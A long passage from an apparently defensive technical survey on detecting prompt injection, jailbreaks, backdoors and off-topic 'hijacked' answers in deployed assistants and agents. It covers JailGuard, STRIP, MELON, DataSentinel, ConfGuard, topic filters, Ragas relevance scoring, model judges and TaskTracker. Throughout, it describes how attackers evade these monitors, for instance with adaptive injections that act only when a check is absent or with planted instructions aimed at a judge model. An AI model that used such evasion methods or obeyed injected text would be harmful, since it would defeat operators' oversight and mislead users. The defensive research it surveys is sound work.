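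The mutators that target key sentences are meant for long attacks that describe an imaginary character or scene, because these attacks tend to repeat the same words. Replacing words with synonyms worked best against a bare planted instruction but poorly against long role-play templates, and it also changed the meaning of harmless questions. Because no single mutator was best against every attack, the standard version mixes three. For text, about half the copies get insertions aimed at key sentences, and the rest either get added punctuation or are translated into another language and back. For images, the three mutators are rotation, blurring and a reduction in the number of colours.

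The test data contained 11,000 items and covered 15 types of attack. Of the 10,000 text items, 2,000 were jailbreaks, 2,000 were injections that hijacked the model's task, and 6,000 were harmless. The other 1,000 items paired text with an image, and 400 of them were attacks. Zhang and colleagues kept only attacks that had already succeeded against the model under test.

| | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
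| Accuracy | 86.14% | 82.90% |
| Attacks caught | 86.10% | 88.25% |
| Harmless inputs flagged | about 14% | about 21% |
| Accuracy of the best rival method | 74.33% | 70.70% |

JailGuard's overall text figures combine jailbreaks with hijacks, but they imply that it caught at least 72% of the hijacks. It caught 86.10% of 4,000 text attacks, or 3,444. Only 2,000 of the attacks were jailbreaks, so it must have caught at least 1,444 of the 2,000 hijacks. It also scored above 70% on ten of the twelve types of text attack. Five of the twelve types are hijacks, so it scored above 70% on at least three of those. Rival methods that look for refusal phrases did much worse on hijacks, because hijacked answers rarely contain such phrases.

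These results probably overstate the method's accuracy. Zhang and colleagues chose the thresholds and the mix of mutators using 70% of the data, then reported accuracy on the whole dataset. The models were GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 and MiniGPT-4, both from 2023. In a sample of 100 attacks, using GPT-4o for the answers improved detection by 2% to 13%, depending on the mutator. But current models follow so few crude injections that the old collection of attacks is a poor guide to what would get through today.

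Eight copies mean eight extra queries for each message. At about 450 tokens per copy, the check used between 3,600 and 4,000 tokens, which cost roughly one cent at GPT-3.5's prices. It added one or two seconds if the copies ran in parallel. Four copies would cost about half as much, with only slightly worse detection. In a sample of 1,000 text items, going from 2 copies to 32 raised the share of attacks caught from 66.25% to 100%, but accuracy peaked between 6 and 14 copies, because a harmless question is more likely to get one oddly worded answer when there are more copies. When asked which pole Antarctica is near, the model usually gave one plain sentence, but a rare rambling answer pushed the divergence to 0.11.

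Open-ended requests cause false alarms for a similar reason. A model that hasn't been hijacked can give eight different lists when asked to suggest names for a group chat. JailGuard flags about one harmless text in seven, so it is better suited to examining a suspicious conversation than to blocking customers automatically.

Zhang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own mutators by padding attacks with frequently used words, so that the heaviest changes would fall on the padding. Detection fell only slightly, from 90% to 84% for targeted replacement and from 84% to 82.5% for targeted insertion. An attacker can avoid the alteration test more simply by using an instruction that doesn't depend on its exact wording. The lighthouse order in the system prompt is an extreme case, but a fluent instruction in a retrieved page might withstand alteration nearly as well.

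### STRIP and the swap test

An earlier form of the swap test appears in *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a method for protecting image classifiers from backdoors. In the paper's main example, an attacker adds a small square to the corner of 600 handwritten digits in the training data and labels them all as 7. The trained classifier classifies ordinary digits with 98.86% accuracy, but it labels almost any digit with the square as a 7.

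To test a suspicious image, STRIP blends it with other digits, one at a time, and runs the classifier on each blend. A clean 8 blended with a 5, a 3 or a 0 gets various labels. An 8 with the square gets the label 7 in every blend. STRIP measures this with entropy,

−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that the classifier gives to label i. The entropy is 0 if the classifier is certain of one label and about 3.3 if it finds all ten digits equally likely. STRIP averages the entropy over the blends and flags an image whose average is too low.

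Like JailGuard, STRIP changes an input and checks how the output responds, but it treats a stable output as the warning sign. The attacker has trained the classifier to react to the square in any picture, so it still reacts when the picture is heavily blended with others. A universal trigger is useful to an attacker because it works whatever else is in the input, and STRIP uses the same property to detect it.

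STRIP missed fewer than 1% of triggered images overall when its threshold was set to wrongly reject 1% of clean ones. It made no errors of either kind on two of its three datasets. Later attacks evaded it. *Live Trojan Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes how to retrain a classifier so that triggered images produce the same spread of entropies as clean ones. The trigger still worked 95.16% of the time, compared with 99.97% when the attack wasn't designed to evade STRIP. In *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024), the attacker changes the classifier's structure. STRIP gave similar entropies for 20 images with and without that trigger and flagged none of them.

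All these results concern image classifiers, so the error rates don't apply to chat assistants. The same idea works for assistants if similarity between answers replaces entropy, since an assistant has no short list of labels. Wu and colleagues' work on language models gives some indirect support. For most of the strings they built by search, the failed answers to unrelated questions resembled one another, and the swap test relies on that kind of resemblance.

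To run the swap test on an assistant, staff need to keep the suspect material in the context. In a RAG system, a new question normally makes the software fetch new documents, so a poisoned page could drop out before the test begins. Staff should instead put each new question into the logged context. If the suspect text came in the customer's own message, they can attach it to each of the other requests, which is closer to what STRIP does. Each request needs a new conversation so that earlier answers don't become part of the context.

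The requests should have clearly different correct answers, since two questions about fees should get similar answers even from a working assistant. A standard greeting or legal notice will also raise every similarity score unless staff remove it first. Staff also need scores for the same requests from a version known to work, because a bank assistant's answers resemble one another more than a general assistant's do.

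A maintenance notice, a forced refusal and a topic hijack all make the answers alike, so someone has to read the answers behind a high score to identify the fault. A hijacked assistant that adapts its stray subject to each question may produce answers different enough to score low. A partial hijack can also score low, because the real answers differ and only the stray sentences match. Comparing the answers sentence by sentence makes the repeated material easier to find. Scoring each answer against its own request is a separate check that can catch what the swap test misses.

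### MELON and agents that act

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, apply much the same idea to agents that use software tools. Their reasoning closely matches the definition of a topic hijack. Let T be the user's task, A the agent's earlier actions and O the results that its tools have returned, such as the text of an email. If O contains an injection that succeeds, then

P(next action | T, A, O) ≈ P(next action | O),

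so the user's task no longer makes much difference. MELON checks for this before the agent acts:

1. Let the agent choose its next action as usual.
2. Run it a second time with the same tool results, but with the user's task replaced by a neutral one, such as summarising the content and following any instructions in it.
3. Store the tool calls from the second run.
4. Stop the agent if a tool call from the normal run closely resembles a stored one, with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

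If an agent asked to summarise a diary tries to send money to a stranger in both runs, the instruction to do so must have come from the tool results. The stored list is needed because the same call can appear at different steps in the two runs, since an agent may finish part of the user's task before starting the attacker's.

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo, a set of simulated jobs in banking, travel, office work and the chat program Slack. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 629 pairings of a task with an attack. The table gives percentages, with attack success averaged over four styles of injection.

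| Model | Attacks succeeding, no defence | With MELON | Tasks completed when not attacked, no defence | With MELON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.06 | 0.24 | 80.41 | 68.04 |
| o3-mini | 15.78 | 0.95 | 57.73 | 50.52 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 28.50 | 1.27 | 74.88 | 63.92 |

The second run roughly doubles the cost of the model calls. With GPT-4o, MELON raised false alarms on nine of the 97 tasks that contained no attack (9.28%). In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues regard these requests as real security risks, but a user who wrote the list would think the assistant was broken.

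Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that got past MELON and found that 48 of them (72.73%) worked through text alone, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. MELON compares only tool calls, so it has nothing to compare when the attack is entirely in the answer, as when a topic hijack adds a paragraph about lighthouses.

A version of MELON that compared the agent's whole output, text as well as tool calls, did much worse. Under the most effective injection, attack success against GPT-4o rose from 0.95% to 17.33%, because the two runs could make the same tool call but surround it with different words. That experiment measured harmful actions, so it doesn't rule out comparing text to detect a topic hijack, where the harm is in the text itself. The neutral task would have to be chosen carefully, because if the user's real request was to summarise a page, a second run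 that also summarises it will give a similar answer with no attack present.

MELON also stops the whole job when it finds an attack. This protects a user's money but can help an attacker who only wants to make the assistant useless. Under the same injection, GPT-4o completed 54.05% of users' tasks with no defence and 32.91% with MELON.

The title of the paper calls the defence provable. The proof concerns a larger version that uses n different neutral tasks and averages their scores. If harmless runs have an expected score μ below the threshold θ, the chance of a false alarm is at most

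exp(−2n(θ − μ)²).

With μ = 0.3, θ = 0.5 and n = 100, the limit on false alarms is about 0.03%, but reaching it requires 100 extra runs. The formula also requires the scores to be independent, but every run reads the same tool results, so one cleverly written text can affect all the scores. The matching limit on missed attacks assumes that an attack scores above the threshold on average, which an attacker can try to prevent.

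In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one, and the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, a search that had no description of the defence succeeded 76% of the time. A search with full knowledge of how MELON works succeeded 95% of the time, because it found injections that took effect in the normal run but not in the masked one. The same approach could defeat a swap test if the attacker can predict the test requests, so staff should vary them and draw them from ordinary customer questions.

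### Planting a question with a known answer

Known-answer detection compares an output with an answer that the defender already knows. Before the assistant reads a document, the software gives it to a separate detection model along with a simple task, which is to repeat a random key and ignore the text that follows. If the document is clean, the detection model should return the key. If the document contains an injection, the model may follow that instead and fail to return it. In symbols, the software treats document x as contaminated if

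k ∉ g(s_k ⊕ x),

where g is the detection model, k is the key and s_k is the task that contains it.

In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) tested this method on seven language tasks, including spotting spam and correcting grammar. The method wrongly flagged between 1% and 10% of clean inputs, depending on the task, and missed up to 21% of injections built by search. An ordinary model used as the detector misses some injections because it does not follow them and still returns the key.

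DataSentinel therefore trains the detection model to be easier to hijack. A program alternates between searching for injections that the current detector would miss and adjusting the detector so that it fails to return the key for those injections but still returns it for clean text. Three rounds took about three hours on one graphics processor and cost less than a dollar. The finished detector flagged at most 1% of clean inputs on any task and missed at most 7% of injections in any combination of task and existing attack. Each check took about 1.6 seconds, compared with 15.3 seconds for the main model's task.

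One of the nine attacks in the study, which makes the assistant apologise and say that it can't finish the task, is close in purpose to a topic hijack. DataSentinel caught all 700 examples of it. The study doesn't include an order to discuss lighthouses, but DataSentinel should have no special difficulty with one, since it also conflicts with repeating a key. DataSentinel did worst when the attacker's task and the user's were both to judge whether a text was positive or negative. It missed 87% of the attacks designed to evade it in that case.

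Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues soon broke the method in general. In *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025), they reduced the detection rate to as little as 1.5%, while the injections succeeded up to 88% of the time. They did this without access to the model's parameters or a search program. The detection task and the document share one context, so an injection can give different instructions depending on whether that task is present. A detector trained to follow injections readily is even easier to control in this way. Nasr and colleagues also bypassed DataSentinel in every case they tried.

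Liu and colleagues had already tested known-answer detection on handwritten attacks based on a similar idea, and it missed no more than 6% of them, except when the two tasks were the same. Their optimism was reasonable given that evidence, but attackers who worked harder evaded detection. Known-answer detection may still catch copied injections with little compute.

The detector also checks only the text that the software gives it, so it would miss a hijack caused by an altered system prompt, a backdoor in the main model or a steered activation. Staff who see a hijack while the detector reports clean documents should look at those causes next.

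### Output that is too certain

The methods above all need extra runs. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead checks a single answer for a sign of hijacking while the model is still writing it. It targets backdoors that make a model print a fixed sentence after a trigger.

A model learns such a sentence unusually well because the sentence is repeated so often in training. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples and the model is trained on the full set three times, it processes the attacker's sentence 3,000 times and each clean example only three times. Later, when the trigger appears, the model writes the sentence with near certainty at every token. In ordinary prose, several continuations are plausible at some points, and the probability of the chosen token drops there.

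ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens with a probability above 0.99. Any other token resets the count to zero. If the count goes above 10, ConfGuard stops the answer and reports a suspected backdoor. The method needs only the probability of each chosen token, which some commercial services provide. In one test, it made answers 0.4% slower.

Wang and colleagues tested it on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using five kinds of trigger. The table gives the average percentage of backdoored answers caught and, in brackets, of clean answers wrongly flagged. SIQA and CommonsenseQA are sets of multiple-choice questions, and UltraChat contains ordinary conversations.

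| Model | SIQA | UltraChat | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.43 (1.65) | 99.30 (5.27) | 97.00 (7.77) |
| DeepSeek-7B | 99.79 (9.42) | 99.66 (3.79) | 97.74 (8.74) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.69 (1.44) | 98.79 (6.02) | 94.06 (18.58) |

False alarm rates varied widely, and for one combination of model, questions and trigger, ConfGuard flagged 27.57% of clean answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen had seen the CommonsenseQA questions or similar ones in training, which would make it assign very high probability to its answers even without an attack. A bank's assistant might also set off false alarms when it recites a legal notice word for word. Raising the probability threshold or requiring a longer run of tokens reduces false alarms but eventually lets some attacks through.

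In these experiments the attacker's output was a download command, a piece of web code, or a sentence that sends the user to a website. The last is closest to an unwanted advertisement, and ConfGuard caught an average of 96% to 99% of those answers on Llama. A topic hijack that always prints the same paragraph about lighthouses should look similar. A hijack that writes a new paragraph each time has many points where several words are plausible, so the count would keep returning to zero. An attacker could probably get the same effect by training the model on several wordings of one message.

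## Detecting a hijack by checking whether the answer is on topic

Comparing several outputs can miss a hijack if the stray subject changes to suit each question. A more direct method is to test whether a single answer belongs in the conversation. Many products offer similar-sounding checks, but they compare different things, and one widely used comparison can't detect a topic hijack.

### Three comparisons

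A checker can work with three texts: the system prompt s, which describes the assistant's job, the user's request u, and the answer y. Each pair of texts gives a different check:

- A request filter compares u with s, to see whether the customer has asked for something the assistant is there to do.
- An answer filter compares y with s, to see whether the reply falls within the assistant's job.
- A relevance check compares y with u, to see whether the reply addresses what the customer asked.

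The table gives the verdict that each check should reach if it works perfectly.

| Conversation with the bank's assistant | Request filter | Answer filter | Relevance check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdraft question, answered with the fee | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Overdraft question, answered with a paragraph on lighthouses | Passes | Flags | Flags |
| Overdraft question, answered with a mortgage advertisement | Passes | Passes | Flags |
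| Request for Python code, answered with the code | Flags | Flags | Passes |

The request filter gives the same verdict in the first three rows because the customer asked the same proper question each time. It computes a function F(s, u) that doesn't take y as an input, so making it more accurate wouldn't help it tell those rows apart. It can still catch an attack in the customer's own message, such as text pasted from a hostile site.

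The answer filter catches the lighthouse hijack but misses a hijack whose subject is part of the bank's business. The relevance check catches both, but it passes a good answer to a request that the assistant should have declined. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) give an example in their study of how well models follow their system prompts. A developer had set up an assistant to write only sales emails. When a user asked it for an email to Tim Cook of Apple about cancelling a subscription, the small model Llama 3.1 8B wrote one. The email was what the user wanted, so the error could be detected only by comparing the email with the system prompt.

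Both filters need a description of the assistant's job that is separate from the live system prompt. Otherwise, if someone inserts an order to discuss lighthouses into that prompt, the filters may count a paragraph about lighthouses as on topic.

### A request filter from Singapore

Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, built a request filter at Singapore's Government Technology Agency. A team about to launch a chatbot has no real conversations to train a filter on, so they had GPT-4o write the training data. It generated system prompts, each with a mix of on-topic and off-topic requests. To keep the results varied, they changed the length of the prompts and supplied random words and examples of real system prompts. The resulting dataset had more than two million pairs of a system prompt and a request.

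They trained two kinds of classifier on these pairs. The bi-encoder feeds the system prompt and the request separately into a small embedding model with 33 million parameters. Added layers let each text influence how the model represents the other, and a final layer turns the two vectors into a probability that the request is off topic. The cross-encoder processes both texts as one sequence, so it can relate any word in the request to any word in the system prompt from the start. Its maximum input length is much shorter, which is a drawback when a system prompt is several pages long.

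The next table gives results on 17,201 synthetic pairs that the classifiers hadn't seen in training. Precision is the share of flagged requests that were off topic, and recall is the share of off-topic requests that the method flagged.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained cross-encoder | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Trained bi-encoder | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o mini, asked directly | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
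| Nearest match among six example requests | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Plain cosine similarity | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.59 |

Cosine similarity rarely flagged a proper request but missed more than half of the off-topic ones. Some of that gap comes from the cutoff. The method's ROC AUC was 0.89, meaning it ranked a random off-topic request as less similar to the system prompt than a random proper one 89% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. A better cutoff would probably have raised the method's F1 a good deal, though not to 0.99.

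The trained classifiers did worse on JailbreakBench, a public set of jailbreak attempts and harmless prompts. The cross-encoder, which had done better on synthetic data, fell to an F1 of 0.72, while the bi-encoder fell to 0.83. Chua and colleagues paired the harmful prompts with random system prompts, reasoning that a harmful prompt is off topic for any sensible business assistant. But a harmless prompt paired with a random system prompt would usually be off topic too, and Chua and colleagues don't say how they paired the harmless ones. Some of the apparent false alarms may therefore have been correct.

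Even so, the drop is a good reason to distrust the 0.99. GPT-4o wrote both the training pairs and the test pairs, so a classifier could do well by learning what GPT-4o tends to write when asked for an off-topic request. The cross-encoder's F1 was still 0.99 on synthetic pairs from Gemini and Claude, and 0.96 on pairs from Llama. But those pairs had much the same form as GPT-4o's, whereas JailbreakBench was created separately.

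Detectors can score higher when the test data resembles the training data. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), a classifier of injected prompts scored 100% when the test examples were a random sample of the data, and 75.5% when most of the test attacks belonged to types left out of training. In the random sample, 70.1% of the test examples began with the same 50 characters as a training example. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained attack detectors on 18 datasets and found that the ROC AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912 when the test used a dataset absent from training. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time, so a detector could often get the right answer by recognising the source. Both papers studied attacks rather than off-topic requests, but the synthetic pairs from Singapore could allow the same kind of shortcut.

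The agency has used the filters internally since September 2024. They take about 0.03 seconds per pair on an ordinary graphics processor. Chua and colleagues recommend retraining them on real requests once a chatbot is running. This is sensible advice for keeping users' requests within an assistant's job, but it won't help when a customer asks a proper question and gets an off-topic answer.

### What commercial topic checks compare

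Nvidia's toolkit NeMo Guardrails includes an "input" check that filters requests by topic, described on its documentation page *topic control*. The developer lists the subjects that the assistant may and may not discuss, and a separate model judges each request against the list.

OpenAI's documentation is less clear about whether its check runs on the user's input or the assistant's answer. *Off Topic Prompts* describes a check in which a language model compares a text with a short description of the business, such as customer support for an online shop. The check's name and sample output suggest that the text is the user's input, and OpenAI's *How to use guardrails* also presents topical checks as a way to detect off-topic questions. In its list of built-in checks, however, OpenAI describes this one as keeping "responses" within the business's scope. If a developer runs it on answers, it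 could catch the lighthouse paragraph. Either way, it doesn't compare the answer with the request, so it would pass the mortgage advertisement. The sample output is also puzzling because the text is unflagged despite a confidence of 0.85 against a threshold of 0.7. Developers should test the check on plainly off-topic text before relying on it.

Chua and colleagues mention two other commercial tools, the "denied topics" in Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails and the "custom categories" in Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety. They describe these as ways to screen out inappropriate inputs, using either example prompts or a classifier built for each application. By this 2024 description, both filter requests. Before buying any such tool, an operator should find out whether it also checks answers and, if so, whether it receives the request along with the answer.

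Organisations that build their own assistants often choose request filters too. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes an assistant for scientists who submit protein structures to a public archive. Before the assistant searches its documents, a quick call to a language model filters out sales pitches, job applications and spam. This saves computation and suits the help desk's purpose, but it can't detect a planted document.

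*Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) describes an assistant for railway engineers that runs two checks. The first rejects a question if its average cosine similarity to the retrieved passages is below 0.3. The second runs after the model has written its answer and applies a cutoff of 0.5. The first check would do little against a planted hub, because a hub resembles many questions and would raise the average.

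### Turning the answer back into a question

The obvious way to build a relevance check is to measure the similarity between the question and the answer. This works poorly because the two are different kinds of text, and a short correct answer may share hardly any words with the question. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, a toolkit for evaluating RAG systems, compare questions with questions instead. Their measure, answer relevance, works like this:

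1. Give a language model the answer, without the real question, and ask it to write a question which that text would answer.
2. Repeat this to get n questions. According to Ragas' *Response Relevancy*, the default is three.
3. Turn the real question q and the generated questions q₁ to qₙ into vectors with an embedding model.
4. Average the cosine similarities:

AR = (1/n) Σ sim(q, qᵢ).

To use the score as an alarm, an operator flags any answer that scores below a cutoff. The toolkit's documentation gives the range as 0 to 1, but *ragR* (2026) points out that an average of cosines can range from −1 to 1, so an occasional negative score isn't an error.

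Suppose a customer asks the bank's assistant, "What do you charge if I go overdrawn?" The similarities in this table are invented, and the cutoff is 0.60.

| Answer | Generated questions, with similarity to the real one | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal: states the fee | How much is the overdraft fee? (0.93) What happens if I go overdrawn? (0.88) What does the bank charge for an overdraft? (0.95) | 0.92 |
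| Hijacked: describes a lighthouse lens | How does a lighthouse lens bend light? (0.14) Who designed the lighthouse lens? (0.11) Why do ships need lighthouses? (0.08) | 0.11 |
| Mixed: states the fee, then describes the lens | How much is the overdraft fee? (0.93) What does the bank charge for an overdraft? (0.95) How does a lighthouse lens bend light? (0.14) | 0.67 |

The hijacked answer falls far below the cutoff, but the mixed answer passes. Raising the cutoff to 0.70 would catch the mixed answer on this run, but the score depends on which part of the answer the questions cover. On another run, the question-writing model might write all three questions about the fee, and the mixed answer would then score about as well as the normal one.

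Scoring each passage separately removes this dependence. The software splits the answer into passages a₁ to aₘ and keeps the lowest score:

min over j of AR(q, aⱼ).

The passage about the fee scores 0.92 and the passage about the lens 0.11, so the answer now fails, and the low score shows which passage is the problem. Scoring passages separately requires generating m times as many questions. It also causes more false alarms, because a greeting, a legal notice or a sentence such as "This applies from the second day" doesn't answer the customer's question when read alone. Whole paragraphs therefore work better than single sentences, and software should remove standard wording before scoring.

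The right cutoff depends on the embedding model. Some models give even unrelated sentences a fairly high similarity, so the railway assistant's cutoff of 0.5 may not work with another model. A hijacked answer also scores closer to a normal one when the hijack adapts to the question. If a customer asks about mortgage rates and the answer concerns lighthouse keepers' mortgages, the generated questions will share a subject with the customer's question and score well above 0.11.

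Es and colleagues tested the measure on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. For each question, people chose the more relevant of two answers, and the measure scored that answer higher 78% of the time. When ChatGPT was asked to score each answer out of ten, its scores matched people's choices only 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. *ARES* (2023) later reported that judges trained for the task were 14.4 percentage points more accurate than Ragas on answer relevance. These results all come from 2023 models. The less relevant answers in the Ragas test were deliberately incomplete, which makes them much harder to spot than answers on a different subject. The measure would probably do better than 78% at separating full hijacks from normal answers, but the test contained no hijacks.

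The measure ignores accuracy, so a wrong fee scores as well as the right one.

### Model judges

A language model can also read the request and the answer and judge whether the answer is on topic. The coin-toss result from 2023 suggests that simply asking it for a score out of ten works poorly. Mu and colleagues gave their judge, GPT-4o, much more specific instructions. They marked the individual rules the assistant had to follow for each of 14 system prompts, and had the judge reason briefly before passing or failing each answer. Its verdicts matched theirs on 94% of 134 answers.

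Some of their tests resemble topic hijacks. In 504 conversations, they tried to draw a model away from its job by showing it 5, 10 or 20 examples of an unrelated task, either role-play or translation. The system prompts told the models to stay on task, so an answer failed if it continued the unrelated task. Strictly, this judge was an answer filter, because it checked answers against the system prompt's rules. It also becomes a relevance check if one of those rules requires answers to address the customer's latest request.

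The wording of a judge's instructions matters a great deal. Mu and colleagues' collection of system prompts includes one for a duck that must reply only in quacks and descriptions of its movements. "Quack" is a correct answer under that prompt, though it would be off-task for a bank's assistant. Fomin tried four sets of instructions for a judge that looks for attacks and found that its accuracy varied with the wording.

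Judges are slower than small classifiers. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) describes a judge that protects public-service chatbots in Singapore. It reads the conversation, drafts a decision, criticizes the draft, and then gives a final verdict with a confidence level, which the software converts into a score between 0 and 1. On 929 messages, a version running on a small, cheap Gemini model caught 138 of 159 attacks and wrongly flagged 30 of 770 harmless messages. It took about 1.5 seconds per message. PromptGuard, a small classifier, took 0.04 seconds but caught only 25 of the attacks.

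This judge looks for attacks in requests, so its error rates don't apply to a judge that checks whether answers are relevant. Its delay is a better guide to how long such a check would take. An extra second and a half before every reply would annoy customers, but an operator can avoid the delay by judging a sample of logged answers afterwards. A topic hijack that affects many users would soon appear in such a sample.

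### Cases that confuse these checks

Request filters and answer filters need a clear boundary between allowed and disallowed subjects, which a general-purpose assistant doesn't have. Chua and colleagues accept this limit and recommend their filter for well-defined, closed-ended jobs. Even narrow jobs have borderline questions, and Lei and colleagues gave questions just outside the assistant's scope a separate label in OffTopicEval. A relevance check avoids the problem because it doesn't need a list of allowed subjects. If a user asks a general assistant about overdrafts, an answer about lighthouses is irrelevant even if the assistant is allowed to discuss lighthouses.

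Customers also change the subject, so a checker that compares each answer with the start of the conversation will raise false alarms. It should compare the answer with the latest request, but a follow-up such as "And for joint accounts?" means little without the earlier messages. A model can rewrite the follow-up as a complete question before the answer is scored. The model should see only the customer's messages, because a few hijacked replies about lighthouses might otherwise lead it to write a question about lighthouses.

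A sensible reply can also score badly. If the assistant asks which account the customer means, the generated questions may have little to do with fees. Staff can collect such replies from normal use and exempt the common ones.

Evasive answers cause the opposite error. From "I'm afraid I can't tell you about overdraft fees", the model would generate a question about overdraft fees, so the answer would score well on similarity alone. Some versions of the measure therefore have the model mark whether an answer is noncommittal. NomaDamas' *Response Relevancy*, which follows the same method as Ragas, sets the score to 0 if every generated question comes with that mark. This exposes refusals, but a low score could then mean a hijack, a refusal or an honest "I don't know". The rule may also miss the hedged answers that DEJA produces, which contain real background on the subject. A judge should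 assess separately whether the answer is on the right subject and whether it gives what the customer asked for. Ragas' *Answer Relevance* gives the example of a question about where France is and what its capital is. The answer "France is in western Europe" is on the subject but leaves out the capital.

The judge is also a language model, and an attacker may have influenced the text it reads. A hijacked answer could include an instruction to rate it as fully relevant, like the planted maths problem that contained a demand for a higher score for its own answer. The question-writing step in answer relevance has the same weakness, since an answer could contain an instruction to write a question about overdrafts. A simpler attack is to repeat the customer's question at the start of the answer before turning to lighthouses, which is another reason to score each passage separately.

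To reduce this risk, the judge should see the request and the answer but not the retrieved documents, so that the attacker's text reaches it only if the assistant repeats it. The judge's output should be limited to a short fixed form, and the software should flag anything else. The judge should also run on a different model from the assistant, because a trigger trained into a shared model would probably affect both roles. An attacker may still be able to manipulate the judge, so an embedding comparison, which doesn't follow instructions, is a useful second check.

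### Detecting drift inside the model

Operators who run an open model can look for a change of task before the model writes anything. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, call such a change task drift and detect it from the model's activations with a tool named TaskTracker:

1. Give the model the user's request alone, inside a template that asks it to list the tasks it is about to carry out. Record the activations at the last token, without letting the model write anything.
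2. Do the same with the retrieved text added.
3. Subtract the first activations from the second:

Δ = h(request and retrieved text) − h(request).

4. Have a simple classifier decide whether Δ looks like the effect of clean text or of text with an instruction in it.

The subtraction removes much of what is specific to the user's request and leaves the effect of the document. It also handles changes of subject, because both readings include any new request from the user.

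The training data paired questions with Wikipedia paragraphs, some of which contained an extra, harmless task. The test added jailbreaks and malicious instructions, which the classifier had never seen. At the best layers, the ROC AUC was at least 0.99 on all six models tested, which ranged from 3.8 billion to about 70 billion parameters. A harder test compared texts that posed questions as instructions to the model with texts that included the same questions in ordinary prose (e.g. "you may be wondering"). In one small model, the ROC AUC was 0.997 at a deep layer but only 0.618 at the first layer, so the deeper activations encode more than whether a question is present.

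On a private collection with longer documents, more languages and subtler wording, the ROC AUC fell to 0.934, and retraining on similar data raised it to 0.989. Fomin objects that the original test drew on the same datasets as the training. This is only partly fair, because the test also used paragraphs and attacks from collections not used in training. But the fall to 0.934 supports his general point that a new source of text is a harder test than a new type of attack.

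Documents that legitimately contain instructions make detection harder. Abdelnabi and colleagues had a model summarise logged ChatGPT conversations, which are full of requests. The activations shifted much further than for ordinary clean text, and the shift returned to normal only when the prompt firmly told the model to ignore any instructions in the conversation.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a later test of this kind of detector against people trying to beat it. In a public competition, hundreds of participants who knew how the defences worked tried to make an email assistant send a message its user hadn't asked for. TaskTracker was harder to get past than a classifier that read only the text, and a model judge was harder still. Some teams beat each defence, and combining all the defences gave the best protection. The judge's result is encouraging because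 the judge had to read the attackers' emails, which could have manipulated it too. But the competition counted unauthorised actions, so it doesn't show how well TaskTracker or the judge would detect an off-topic answer.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that many detectors that read activations respond to features of the conversation as well as to the injection. Researchers usually train them on agents' conversations, where injections tend to arrive at predictable points and make the text longer. A classifier given only seven numbers about position and length, and no data from the model, reached a ROC AUC of 0.91 to 0.98. A detector trained in the usual way flagged a median of 80% of harmless moments that matched an attack in everything except the injected text. Adding such matched cases to the training data reduced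 this to 17%. But in unfamiliar applications, the retrained detector flagged only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the usual one. TaskTracker is less exposed to this problem because both of its readings come from the same conversation.

Whether a detector responds to the presence of an injection or to its effect on the answer also matters when investigating a hijack. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) tested five detectors, not including TaskTracker, on 2,000 attacks against each of two recent open models, and separated the successful attacks from the failed ones. The table gives the ROC AUC for two of the detectors, with the Qwen model first and the Gemma model second.

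| Detector | What it reads | Attacks that worked | Attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | How far attention moves away from the user's instruction | 0.949, 0.887 | 0.691, 0.636 |
| PIShield | Activations at the last token of the prompt | 0.637, 0.821 | 0.898, 0.980 |

PIShield was better at recognising injections that the model had ignored, while Attention Tracker was better at recognising those it had followed. TaskTracker seems to fall between them, since its readings were about the same whether or not the model carried out the planted task. Most current models ignore most injections, so TaskTracker will often flag a document that contains an instruction even though the customer got a good answer. Staff can inspect the flagged document and use a relevance check on the answer to find out whether the customer was affected.

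TaskTracker is likely to miss attacks that are present in both readings, because the subtraction should largely cancel them out. These include an order added to the system prompt, a saved memory that the software puts there, and a trigger in the customer's own message. A relevance check can still catch all of these, because it looks at the answer regardless of where the attack came in.

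## Testing the checks, setting thresholds and restoring service

Before relying on a relevance check or any other detector, an operator needs to know how often it misses a hijack and how often it flags a normal answer. Both rates depend on the assistant, its documents and the questions its customers ask, so published figures are only a rough guide, and the operator has to measure the rates on the system that will use the detector.

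### Matched runs

A good basic test runs each question four times: on clean material and with an attack added, each with the defence off and then on. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested defences for RAG systems this way. Their attacker planted passages to make the assistant give a chosen false answer. Let r be the share of questions for which that answer appears, on clean (c) or poisoned (p) material, without (0) or with (1) the defence. Then

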